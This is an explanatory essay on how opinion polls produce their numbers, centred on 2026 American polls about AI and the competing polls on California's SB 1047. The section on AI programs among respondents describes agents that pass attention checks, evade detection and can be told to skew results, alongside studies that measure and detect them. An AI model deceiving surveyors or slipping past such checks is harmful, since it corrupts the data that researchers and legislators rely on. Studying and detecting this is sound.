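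The share of people who give an opinion on an invented issue falls sharply when they can easily decline. In one of Bishop's experiments, adding the option "haven't thought much about this issue" cut the share from 24% to 4%, according to HuffPost's *Beware*. HuffPost and the polling company YouGov repeated the question online in 2013 with "unsure" as an option, and 15% gave an opinion. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) similarly found that 15% of British respondents took a side on an invented Monetary Control Bill and 11% on an invented Agricultural Trade Bill. The question offered a neutral middle answer, which probably attracted many people who were unsure.

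Many of the respondents were making a reasonable guess. Some Americans supported the Monetary Control Act because they assumed it would control inflation, although it dealt with banks. In Britain, Labour supporters were more likely than others to favour the Agricultural Trade Bill, perhaps because they thought it was about helping poor countries. These answers express real values, but a legislator cannot learn from them whether the public supports the bill.

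They also show how easily wording can produce a division. When the 2013 poll described repealing the Public Affairs Act as President Obama's proposal, 39% of Republicans disagreed, compared with 3% of Democrats. When it described repeal as a proposal by Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. A newspaper could have reported either result as a partisan split over the law.

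Invented laws are an extreme case, and even then most people declined to judge them. The experiments are most relevant to polls on bills that few people have heard of, and they do not show that a third of the answers to every poll are empty. Pollsters also cannot rely on people's stated interest in politics to identify the empty answers. In Britain, people who said they were more interested were more likely to give an opinion on the invented bills, while those who knew more about politics tended to be less likely to.

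### Answers drawn from what comes to mind

John Zaller and Stanley Feldman (1992) took a position between Converse's view that many respondents guess and Achen's view that people have fixed attitudes. They proposed that most people hold several conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever come to mind. Someone who has just read about job losses may favour a strict AI law, then oppose it after reading about a medical discovery made with AI, even if their beliefs haven't changed.

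This can look like guessing. Suppose 60% of a person's considerations favour a law, and one comes to mind at random in each interview. The chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. This person has a lasting inclination towards the law, but their consistency is barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. The wording and order of questions also affect what comes to mind. A 2007 post on the mailing list of AAPOR, the American association of survey researchers, quotes Zaller and Feldman's conclusion that "people are using the questionnaire to decide what their 'attitudes' are".

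A defender of polls can answer that the considerations are still people's own. If different things come to mind for different people, a large sample should reflect the overall balance. That works less well when the same news story or question phrase influences everyone, because a larger sample does not remove a shared influence. Zaller concluded that democracy depends on competition among the political and intellectual elites who supply people with considerations.

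### Whether the errors cancel out

*The Rational Public* (1992), by Page and Shapiro, is the most influential general defence of polls. They examined more than a thousand policy questions that American pollsters had repeated in the same words over about fifty years. More than half showed no significant change in overall opinion. When opinion did change, it was usually an understandable response to events such as wars and economic trouble. Page and Shapiro argued that individuals' random errors cancel out in a large sample, so the public as a whole can be steady and sensible even if many of its members are not.

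To see how much guessing can distort a poll under Converse's model, suppose that 30% of respondents have a real opinion, that 80% of them favour a policy, and that the guessers split evenly. Measured support will be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 59%. The poll correctly shows majority support but puts it far below the 80% among people with real opinions. If support among those people then falls by ten points, measured support falls by only three, so the poll captures the direction of a trend more reliably than the level of support.

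The result can be worse if the guessers lean one way. Suppose 40% of people with real opinions favour the policy, but 60% of the guessers say yes. The poll then finds 54% in favour (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6), even though most people with real opinions don't favour the policy. The experiments with invented laws show that guessers can lean this way. Among British respondents who took a side on the Monetary Control Bill, supporters outnumbered opponents by two to one.

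Stable results are weak evidence that the errors have cancelled, because a question that pushes people towards yes will do so every time a pollster repeats it. Scott Althaus (1998) estimated how Americans would answer if everyone were as well informed as the most knowledgeable respondents, and found that the overall result would change on many questions. Page and Shapiro's evidence that opinion responds to events is stronger, since pure guessing would not do that. Their evidence supports using polls to follow trends on familiar issues more than it supports relying on a single percentage on a new issue.

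### Polls in place of protest

Ginsberg argues that once polls become the normal measure of opinion, the resulting opinion is milder and easier for a government to live with. Before polling, people who wanted to make their views known had to write, organise, march or strike. In London in April 1831, supporters of electoral reform demanded that householders put lights in their windows, and broke the windows of those who did not. Such actions take effort or risk, so the people who take them tend to care a great deal. A poll removes the effort and gives people who hardly care the same weight as those who care most. Respondents also answer only questions that someone else has chosen, when they might otherwise have made demands of their own.

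He gives several examples. President Richard Nixon's administration used polls to claim that a "silent majority" was on its side against the protesters. In 1947 polls suggested that union members were less worried than their leaders about the Taft–Hartley Act, which restricted unions, and this encouraged some members of Congress from strongly unionised areas to vote for it. When residents of the American South were sabotaging a federal conservation project, the agency surveyed them to find out why, used the results to persuade them more effectively, and carried on.

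Part of the reply comes from Ginsberg's own chapter. He accepts that polls are more representative than protesters or self-appointed spokesmen, and that they have drawn attention to problems that people who write to legislators might never have mentioned. The unions lost influence in 1947 partly because polls contradicted what their leaders said about the members. Ginsberg thinks workers were still worse off, because organised groups are the most effective way to put pressure on a government. That may be true, but it is an argument for strong unions even when their leaders misjudge what members think.

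His examples show that officials used polls to manage dissent, but not that polling reduced it. He counts at least 44 major anti-war protests in the United States in 1970, when polls were already routine. Polls can also work against a government. President Lyndon Johnson cited them for years as proof that the public supported the Vietnam War, but he eventually realised that opinion had turned, and this weighed heavily in his decision not to run again. In *Opinion Research and Publicness*, the philosopher Theodor Adorno (1964) thought that opinion research could reveal how far others had manipulated people's views, as long as researchers did not treat the answers as the final truth.

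A more limited version of Ginsberg's objection holds despite these replies. Protests show how much people are willing to give up for a cause, and often raise matters no pollster has asked about. Officials lose that information when they dismiss a protest because a poll shows little concern.

### What better technique could fix

Pollsters already have tools for several of these problems. They can publish the non-replies, ask several questions on a subject, vary the wording and order, and let people say they have not thought about an issue. They can also ask how strongly people feel, although people can claim strong feelings in an interview without giving anything up.

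These tools can conflict. In 1978, when the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, explicitly offered "don't know" on a question about whether people were liberal or conservative, the share choosing it rose from 4.7% to 22.4%. Offering "don't know" removes many non-attitudes, but it may also remove people who have thought about the issue and are torn. Smith estimated that these torn people account for a third to a half of non-answers in American election surveys. If those who drop out are poorer or less educated, the poll loses some of the equality that Verba valued. A pollster can report the results with and without the option, but must still choose which result to put in the headline.

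Better polling methods can only partly address Bourdieu's objection about the choice of questions. Open questions let respondents raise subjects, but whoever pays for the poll still decides which subjects to pursue. A poll also cannot measure a considered opinion that people have not formed, which is one reason some reformers prefer deliberation.

Better polling methods cannot resolve the dispute over equal weighting, because Blumer's objection would still apply if the sample were perfectly representative and every answer were valid. Whether a count of separate individuals should stand for the public depends on what one thinks representation is for. Verba's answer is a good reason to give polls some weight against organised interests, but it does not show that a poll majority should decide policy.

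## How a survey about AI produces its number

In March 2026, interviewers for Quinnipiac University telephoned 1,397 American adults and asked whether AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, or more harm than good. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 55% expected more harm, 34% expected more good and 11% gave no opinion. To get those percentages, the pollsters drew a sample, worded a question, chose which answers to offer and weighted the replies. Someone then picked a result for the headline. Any of these steps can change the reported number by more than the poll's margin of error.

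### The sample and the margin of error

Quinnipiac dialled landline and mobile numbers at random, which makes its poll a probability sample. Probability theory can then estimate how far the result is likely to be off through the luck of the draw. If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the percentage would vary from sample to sample. About 95% of samples come within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly, so pollsters usually quote it for *p* = 0.5. For Quinnipiac's poll that gives 1.96 × √(0.25/1,397), or about 2.6 points.

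Quinnipiac published a margin of error of 3.3 points, which includes the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase a survey's variance over that of a simple random sample. A simple random sample of 1,397 people, the number Quinnipiac interviewed, would have a margin of 2.62 points. Variance is proportional to the square of the margin, so the design effect was (3.3/2.62)², or about 1.6, and the interviews were about as precise as 880 from a simple random sample. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives both the margin and the design effect for its survey of 1,320 adults, so the calculation can be checked. The simple margin is 2.70 points and the design effect is 1.67, which gives a full margin of 2.70 × √1.67, or 3.49 points, compared with the published 3.48.

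Much of the design effect comes from weighting. Suppose adults under 30 make up 20% of the population but only 10% of a sample of 1,000. The pollster can count each of the 100 young respondents as two people and each of the other 900 as 0.89 of a person. This corrects the age balance but makes the result depend more heavily on the 100 young respondents. A common approximation of the design effect is *n* × Σ*w*²/(Σ*w*)², where *w* is each person's weight, which gives 1.11 in this example. Real polls adjust for several characteristics at once, so their design effects are larger.

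The published margin applies to a single percentage. The gap between two answers has a margin nearly twice as wide, because a respondent who switches from one to the other changes both. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in the same sample, the formula is

1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*)

Quinnipiac found a 21-point gap between the shares expecting more harm and more good. The margin of error on that gap is about 6 points after multiplying by the square root of the design effect, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the lead. On health care, 45% expected more harm and 43% more good. The margin on that 2-point gap is also about 6 points, so the poll doesn't show which side was ahead.

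### What the margin leaves out

The margin-of-error formula accounts only for random sampling error. A larger sample reduces that error but doesn't correct bias. The Literary Digest received nearly 2.4 million ballots in 1936, for which the formula gives a margin of 0.06 points, but the magazine underestimated Roosevelt's share of the vote by almost 20 points.

This matters most for opt-in panels, whose members signed themselves up, usually for payment. Nobody knows how likely any given person was to join, so the formula's main assumption fails. Pollsters try to correct the sample afterwards by matching and weighting. *National Survey of American Adults* (Cluverius and Castro Cornejo, 2026) reports a margin of 4.05 points for a sample that the polling company YouGov matched down from 1,092 interviews to 1,000. CBS News (2026) reports a margin of 2.7 points for a YouGov survey of 2,064 adults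 on AI, weighted by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. Such margins are meaningful only if the matching and weighting removed the bias.

Weighting a survey about AI by age or education may not correct for a panel with too many AI users. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, and 9% expected it to be positive. Heavy users split evenly, at 29% each. Suppose an online panel contained 5% non-users instead of Annenberg's 21%, and 55% heavy users instead of 34%. If the weights did not correct for this, the overall result would shift from 39% negative and 18% positive to about 35% and 22%. Interviewing ten times as many people from the same panel would make the margin of error much smaller but would not correct the result.

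*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) leaves opt-in panels out of its comparison of AI surveys for this reason. It cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

Most errors are much smaller than that, and opt-in polls often agree with better samples. Probability samples have a bias problem too, because most of the people pollsters contact don't take part. But pollsters at least know whom they tried to reach, and people can't add themselves to the sample.

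### Five surveys with different questions

Roser's five surveys, all from 2026, used probability samples of American adults, so their results differ mostly because of the questions. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the Ipsos results.

| Pollster | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew | More concerned than excited: 52% | Equally concerned and excited: 37% | More excited than concerned: 9% |
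| Annenberg | Negative impact on the US: 39% | Equally positive and negative: 35% | Positive impact on the US: 18% |
| Quinnipiac | More harm than good in daily life: 55% | Not offered | More good than harm in daily life: 34% |
| Ipsos | Bad for society: 57% | Not offered | Good for society: 42% |

In the fifth survey, by Gallup, 9% gave the positive answer. Roser concludes that wording matters but that negative views outnumber positive ones in every survey.

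The lead is more than five to one in Pew's survey but less than one and a half to one in Ipsos's. A campaigner against AI could quote Pew and an industry group could quote Ipsos, and both would be quoting a good survey accurately. Much of the difference is probably because Pew offers a middle answer and Ipsos doesn't. People with mixed feelings have to pick a side for Ipsos, and many seem to pick the positive one. The questions also differ in subject, since a person can worry about AI without thinking it bad for society. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and give each half a different version of the question.

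Pew's 9% is the share of Americans who are more excited than concerned about AI, which is also easy to misread as the share who are excited at all. Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, and 35% said they were very or somewhat excited while 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned, so at least 15% were both. Most excited people were evidently at least as concerned.

Roser's title goes too far if it means every possible question. Negative answers no longer outnumber positive ones when pollsters ask about some specific uses of AI or about people's own lives. In an earlier Annenberg survey from February and March, 57% expected AI to have a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one. In the Ipsos poll, 50% of all respondents said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. ABC News put the result about society in its headline, though the result about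 respondents personally was just as accurate.

The balance of opinion can also reverse when respondents judge statements one at a time. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 45% of Americans agreed that scientific and technological uses of AI will improve the average person's life, and 35% agreed that they will worsen it. But 70% agreed that these uses will have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that they will have valuable ones. Respondents could agree with both statements in a pair, so a journalist could report a majority for or against AI from the same page.

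Changes over time are safer to report if the question stays the same. The share of Quinnipiac's respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew's ratio of negative to positive answers rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026, but Pew had changed the wording. In 2021 it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech and pictures as examples, which may have sounded less threatening. Gallup (2026), by contrast, found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026.

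### Pace, regulation and extinction

The clearest result in the 2026 polls is about the pace of AI development. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel in late September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", as did 54% of Republicans.

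Other pollsters found much the same with different answer options and samples. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows 63% choosing "too quickly", 2% "too slowly" and 16% "not sure", which Pew also offered. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports equivalent figures of 59% and 6% from a January Fox News poll. YouGov (2026) found 71% and 2% in early May, using its opt-in panel. Across all of these polls, people who think AI is moving too fast outnumber those who think it is too slow by at least eight to one.

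Support for more regulation is nearly as consistent. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI and 13% said it was. Annenberg also let respondents choose "too much" or "about the right amount", and 68% still said the government had done too little. In the spring survey, even 43% of those who expected AI's impact to be very positive said it had done too little, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

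Figures on human extinction are much less consistent:

- 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, in Quinnipiac University's September poll, also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, in a September poll for Politico.
- 33% saw a high risk of extinction, in the Ipsos poll.
- 27% of registered voters thought extinction likely, according to The Argument (2026), an American magazine.

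These results are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could reasonably be concerned and call it a real possibility, but would probably not call it likely. Roser treats the 73% as the share who believe there is a risk, which is fair as long as readers don't take it to mean that three-quarters of Americans expect extinction.

Answer options also changed the result when pollsters asked which party would handle AI better. Fox News (2026) reported that 51% of registered voters chose the Democrats and 46% the Republicans in April. AP-NORC let people say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The Fox poll alone would not show how weak those preferences were.

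### When slowing down has a price

People can say that AI is developing too fast without giving anything up, but a policy to slow it down might require them to. AP-NORC asked people to rate the importance of several government priorities separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about 8 in 10 thought it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. People could rate both highly, so the results don't show which they would give up.

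In the September poll for Politico, respondents largely agreed about the danger but split over whether it was acceptable to slow down to reduce it if that could mean falling behind other countries. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, says that President Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead.

Mentioning China does not always have this effect. In a Fox News poll from December 2025, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach that would manage AI's risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes this result as broad support for careful development. But the careful option, as Balara describes it, came with a benefit and no stated drawback. Politico's question stated the drawback, which may explain much of the difference, though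 the polls were also nine months apart.

Quinnipiac's September poll mentioned a milder drawback and no rival country. It found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported in its headline a preference for slowing AI rather than stopping it. Most Americans therefore seem willing to accept slower progress, but divided if it means losing a lead over China. None of these is a push question, which a pollster words to move people towards an answer, but even neutral pollsters had to choose which drawbacks to mention, and whether they found a majority depended on that choice.

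American results are also a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world. Ipsos's *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey in 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Comparisons like this have further sources of error. "Nervous" may be a stronger word in one language than in another, and where many people are offline, an online survey tends to reach those who are richer, more urban and better educated. So the broad regional pattern is more trustworthy than the exact gap between two countries.

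### AI programs among the respondents

A newer problem with online surveys is that some respondents may not be people. Political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes surveys on its own while maintaining a consistent identity. Westwood (2025) reports in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* that the agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. An operator could also instruct it to skew a poll's result in a chosen direction. If 10% of a sample were programs that all answered "about right" on the pace of AI, a true figure of 64% for "too fast" would come out at 58%, an error twice AP-NORC's margin.

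Westwood showed that such an agent could work, but not that many are in use. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that he treated different problems as one. A person may use a chatbot to help write an answer, or may send an agent to a survey through a link. It is much harder for an agent to join a panel on its own, build up a believable history there and avoid the company's checks on identity and devices. They say Westwood tested an agent on surveys, but not inside a working panel. One of these critics works for Prolific, which recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it.

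Prolific also funded a study that found little contamination. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that researchers examined about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. They flagged 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth source, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test its detection tool.

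The best evidence so far comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that separated the two groups well. Only 2.4% of the in-person group failed any of the five. Across seven online platforms, that rate ranged from 6% at Prolific to 41% at Mechanical Turk. The choice of platform clearly matters a great deal, although some of those who failed may have been humans pasting in text, and the samples were small, with 76 to 205 respondents per platform.

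Zhang and colleagues also showed that the suspect responses can change a finding. They asked how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. Mechanical Turk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people the researchers had met in person. Once the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

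An expert who knew all the tests built an agent that escaped detection every time. The agent cost $6.23 per survey to run and participants earned $1, so nobody would use it to make money. That cost is less reassuring for political polls, because someone who wanted to shift a result could run 500 such surveys for about $3,100, if they could also get 500 accounts past the panel's checks.

Human fraud may still be the larger problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes networks of people who share advice on getting into paid surveys, including some from other countries who speak little English. Real participants also seem to get help with their answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or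 paste text on a page with an open question. They may not all have used a chatbot, but the result casts doubt on answers to open questions, which are the main way respondents can raise a subject the pollster left out.

Probability samples offer some protection against automated answers, because the pollster picks the phone numbers or addresses and a program cannot sign itself up. But a randomly chosen panel member could still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire.

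### Simulated respondents

Some researchers openly use a language model in place of human respondents. They describe a person to the model, for example a 45-year-old Republican nurse in Ohio, and ask it to answer a survey question as that person would. They repeat this with many profiles that together match the population, and count the answers. This method is quick and costs far less than interviewing people.

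Early results were encouraging. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, the backgrounds of real survey respondents and found that it reproduced many of the differences between American social groups. A year later, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and simulated each of them. The simulations predicted people's survey answers about 85% as accurately as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* reviews this research, along with warnings that the models may spread political bias and make the data less diverse than the population.

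Other tests have been less favourable. *Simulating Public Opinion* describes an earlier project that compared models' answers with those of 60 American demographic groups and found large mismatches. These shrank only modestly when researchers told the model which group to imitate. The paper argues that age, race and similar traits are often not enough, and adds people's attitudes and moral views to the profiles. That may improve the predictions, but learning those attitudes requires surveying real people.

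Simulated answers also tend to vary too little. In an extreme case, if 55% of people in every social group expected harm from AI, a model that always gave each group's most likely answer would report 100%. *Psychometric applications of generative artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, concludes that simulated answers may help researchers weed out bad questions but cannot replace human samples for estimating how common something is.

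A model can also miss a change in opinion after its training. Between early spring and summer 2026, the share of Annenberg's respondents who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%. A simulation based on older material would probably have missed that rise.

Better models may fix some of these faults, but even a perfectly accurate simulation would be open to the objection that nobody was consulted. Adults across the country had a chance of being called for Quinnipiac's poll, even though it left out nearly all of them, and those who were called could give an answer no one had predicted. A simulation gives nobody that chance, so participation cannot give it legitimacy. It is easier to defend as preparation for a real survey. *Adaptive political surveys and GPT-4* uses simulated answers to train a system that chooses which questions to ask real people.

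### What a good survey can settle

A good survey can establish how common an opinion is when people already hold one. No more than 8% of Americans called the current pace of AI development too slow in any of the polls above, so it is wrong to say that Americans want faster development. A survey can also show whether opinion has changed. In Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, 1,241 people took part in both, and the 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres was far outside the margin of error, but the small fall in the share expecting a negative impact on the country was not.

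Most answers about AI in general probably reflect real attitudes rather than non-attitudes. People's answers about AI's expected impact in the two Annenberg surveys had a correlation of 0.64, higher than the 0.3 to 0.5 that made Converse suspicious. But the Annenberg surveys were only four months apart, while Converse's were two years apart.

Surveys are less informative about how much an issue matters to people unless pollsters make respondents choose among issues. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Legislators who expect those worried voters to punish them over AI might be wrong.

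General support for regulation also does not imply support for any particular law. In Annenberg's spring survey, a third of respondents were unsure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. When Quinnipiac asked whether the people leading AI development represented respondents' interests, 46% chose the answer that they didn't know enough to say. A legislator can safely conclude from these polls that the public would welcome more regulation, but not that it prefers one bill to another.

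The trade-off with China is harder still, because it depends on facts that respondents don't have. Nobody can tell them how far the United States would fall behind if it slowed down, or whether China would slow down too. A pollster can put an assumption into the question, but then the answers show what people want only if that assumption is true.

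## Polls paid for by one side of the fight over AI law

Most of the surveys described so far came from universities, news organisations and research centres that were not trying to pass or defeat a bill. Campaigners and industry groups commission polls too, often while legislators are deciding how to vote. In 2024 both sides did this over California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), and their polls put public support at between 28% and 78%.

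State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* in the California Legislature in February 2024. It covered AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. The July version required developers to write a safety protocol and to be able to shut a model down. They could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The state's Attorney General could sue developers who broke the rules.

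### Seven polls on one bill

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, commissioned the first poll, according to an article in the magazine The American Prospect that criticized the bill's opponents. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) described the result as bipartisan support "at levels rarely witnessed".

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours regulation, followed with three polls of its own. It says openly that they are meant to "channel how Americans feel about artificial intelligence and pressure lawmakers to take action". It also says it wants to "gauge and shape public opinion", two aims that can conflict. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, called the July result a "decisive public mandate" in *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047*. In August, *Californians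 Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* called the mandate "undeniable".

The California Chamber of Commerce then publicised a poll that found more opposition than support (Rosenblatt, *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, 2024). Two more polls came out in September, while the bill was awaiting Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. Economic Security Project Action, a co-sponsor of the bill, announced one in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024). AIPI wrote the other with Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of regulating AI, and published it as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

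| Interviews in 2024 | Commissioner | How the main question presented the bill | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | Safety tests and "reasonable safeguards" against catastrophic harm; no argument against | 77% support |
| 9 July | AIPI | Safety tests and liability, then arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| 4–5 August | AIPI | The bill as then written | 65% support, 25% oppose |
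| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | A new agency, fines on startups and companies leaving; no argument in favour | 28% support, 46% oppose |
| Late August | AIPI | Safety tests and liability | 70% support |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | Nearly the same as in May, but asked nationwide | 78% support, 12% oppose |
| 13–14 September | AIPI and Dean Ball | Audits, a new state board and lawsuits, then arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |

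The rise in support from 59% to 65% over the summer in AIPI's three polls could be chance. The published margins of error were 5.2 and 4.9 points, so the margin on the difference is √(5.2² + 4.9²), or about 7 points.

### Which words did the work

Differences between the samples explain little of the spread. David Binder Research chose Californians from the official voter file, while YouGov used a national opt-in panel. Both described the bill in nearly the same words and found 77% and 78% in favour. AIPI and the Chamber each surveyed about 1,000 Californians online in the same nine days of August. They described the bill differently, and their support figures were 37 points apart.

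The Chamber asked a push question, one worded to steer respondents toward opposing the bill. It told them that the bill would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", and that small startups could face fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for not carrying out "orders from state bureaucrats". It added that some people feared such rules would drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. It gave no reason to support the bill and did not mention safety. Just before this question, respondents had read that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in the state within five years, and 80% had said it was important for California to lead the industry.

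The Chamber's spokeswoman told The American Prospect that the wording came directly from the bill. Her claim is partly true of the wording about the agency. The July text created a Frontier Model Division, but developers would have written their own safety protocols. The division's tasks included reviewing developers' yearly certifications and updating the definition of a covered model. Legislators had removed the division by the time the Chamber publicised its poll, although the California Legislature's final text kept a supervisory board.

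The claim about small startups was misleading. The $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any model then known, according to The American Prospect. The July text also covered anyone who adapted a covered model using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever the cost, but few small companies could have afforded that much computing, and the final text added a $10 million minimum. The penalties were for breaking duties set out in the bill, not for disobeying officials. The bill would still have applied to a company that left California but continued to do business there.

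Wiener called the question the most manipulative "push poll" question he had ever seen. The Chamber ran a real survey that included a push question. Survey researchers usually reserve the term "push poll" for fake surveys, in which callers spread attacks on a candidate and have no interest in the answers.

The supporters' questions were more accurate but selective. The May question gave only the case for the bill and left out the new agency and the audits. Teri Olle of Economic Security California, another co-sponsor, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst". A few weeks later its sister organisation, Economic Security Project Action, commissioned the national poll, which was as one-sided as the May one. A California Assembly committee's short, neutral summary mentioned both the $100 million threshold and the new division. None of the questions quoted here mentioned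 the threshold, which was probably the most useful fact for anyone worried about startups.

### How firm the support was

AIPI's July poll asked the same 1,000 people several questions about the bill, and their support depended on which part of it the question described. The full results, in the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), show that 74% supported requiring safety measures "to prevent hazardous capabilities", while 53% supported creating the Frontier Model Division to oversee compliance.

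When AIPI asked whether state legislators should vote for the bill, 47% were in favor and 38% were unsure, compared with 59% support on the main question. AIPI's press release left out the 47%. AIPI also asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, without offering "not sure" as an answer, and 60% chose "just right". Many of them had probably first heard of the bill a few minutes earlier.

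Leaving out "not sure" also helps explain September's headline figure of 80%. In YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), respondents could only tell Newsom to sign the bill or reject it, and 80% chose "sign it". In AIPI's July poll, 52% wanted him to sign, 14% wanted a veto and 34% were unsure. Without the unsure group, the share for signing becomes 52/(52 + 14), or 79%. The polls covered different populations, but the calculation shows how a bare majority can become four-fifths without anyone changing their mind. Bourdieu had made the same complaint about newspapers that left out people who did not reply.

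### A question both sides wrote

Colson and Ball drafted the September questions together because critics had objected to AIPI's earlier wording. The main question was about 140 words long. It listed the bill's requirements, then gave the opponents' argument that the bill could harm open-source AI and concentrate power in a few companies, and the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

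Joint wording lets each side remove loaded phrases and makes it harder for either to disown the result. The joint result of 62% to 25% was close to AIPI's 65% to 25% in August and far from the Chamber's 28% to 46%. This suggests that the Chamber's wording had probably reversed the lead and that AIPI's had probably not created it.

But Ball did not speak for every opponent. The main question left out the Chamber's argument that companies would move away, which might have persuaded more people than a warning about open-source software. The sample was still opt-in, and AIPI interviewed people only in English, while David Binder Research had also interviewed in Spanish. Nobody combined the May poll's better sample with the September poll's better question.

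Balanced wording also cannot give people an opinion they did not have before the interview. Nearly everyone was reacting to 140 words about an unfamiliar bill, much as Bishop's respondents reacted to the title of a law he had invented. When Colson and Ball asked whose arguments people agreed with more, 54% chose the supporters and 28% the opponents. When they listed prominent people and groups on each side, the supporters led by 48% to 33%. The two questions differ too much to show whether anyone changed their mind, but the results suggest a real campaign could have reduced support.

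The amendments are another reason for doubt. In early August, AIPI reported that 56% of respondents wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division and 51% opposed letting companies redact their published safety protocols. Legislators soon removed the division and allowed redactions, yet support for the bill was about the same in September. Most respondents were probably judging the general idea of AI safety rules, which they seem to have favoured, rather than the details on which AIPI claimed a mandate.

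### The veto and the narrower law

The legislature passed the bill by large margins in late August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone would use them in high-risk settings, and might give people a false sense of security about smaller models. None of the polls' main questions had covered these objections. Fortune (2024) also reported pressure from OpenAI, which warned that businesses might leave, and from Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. None of this shows how much weight Newsom gave the polls.

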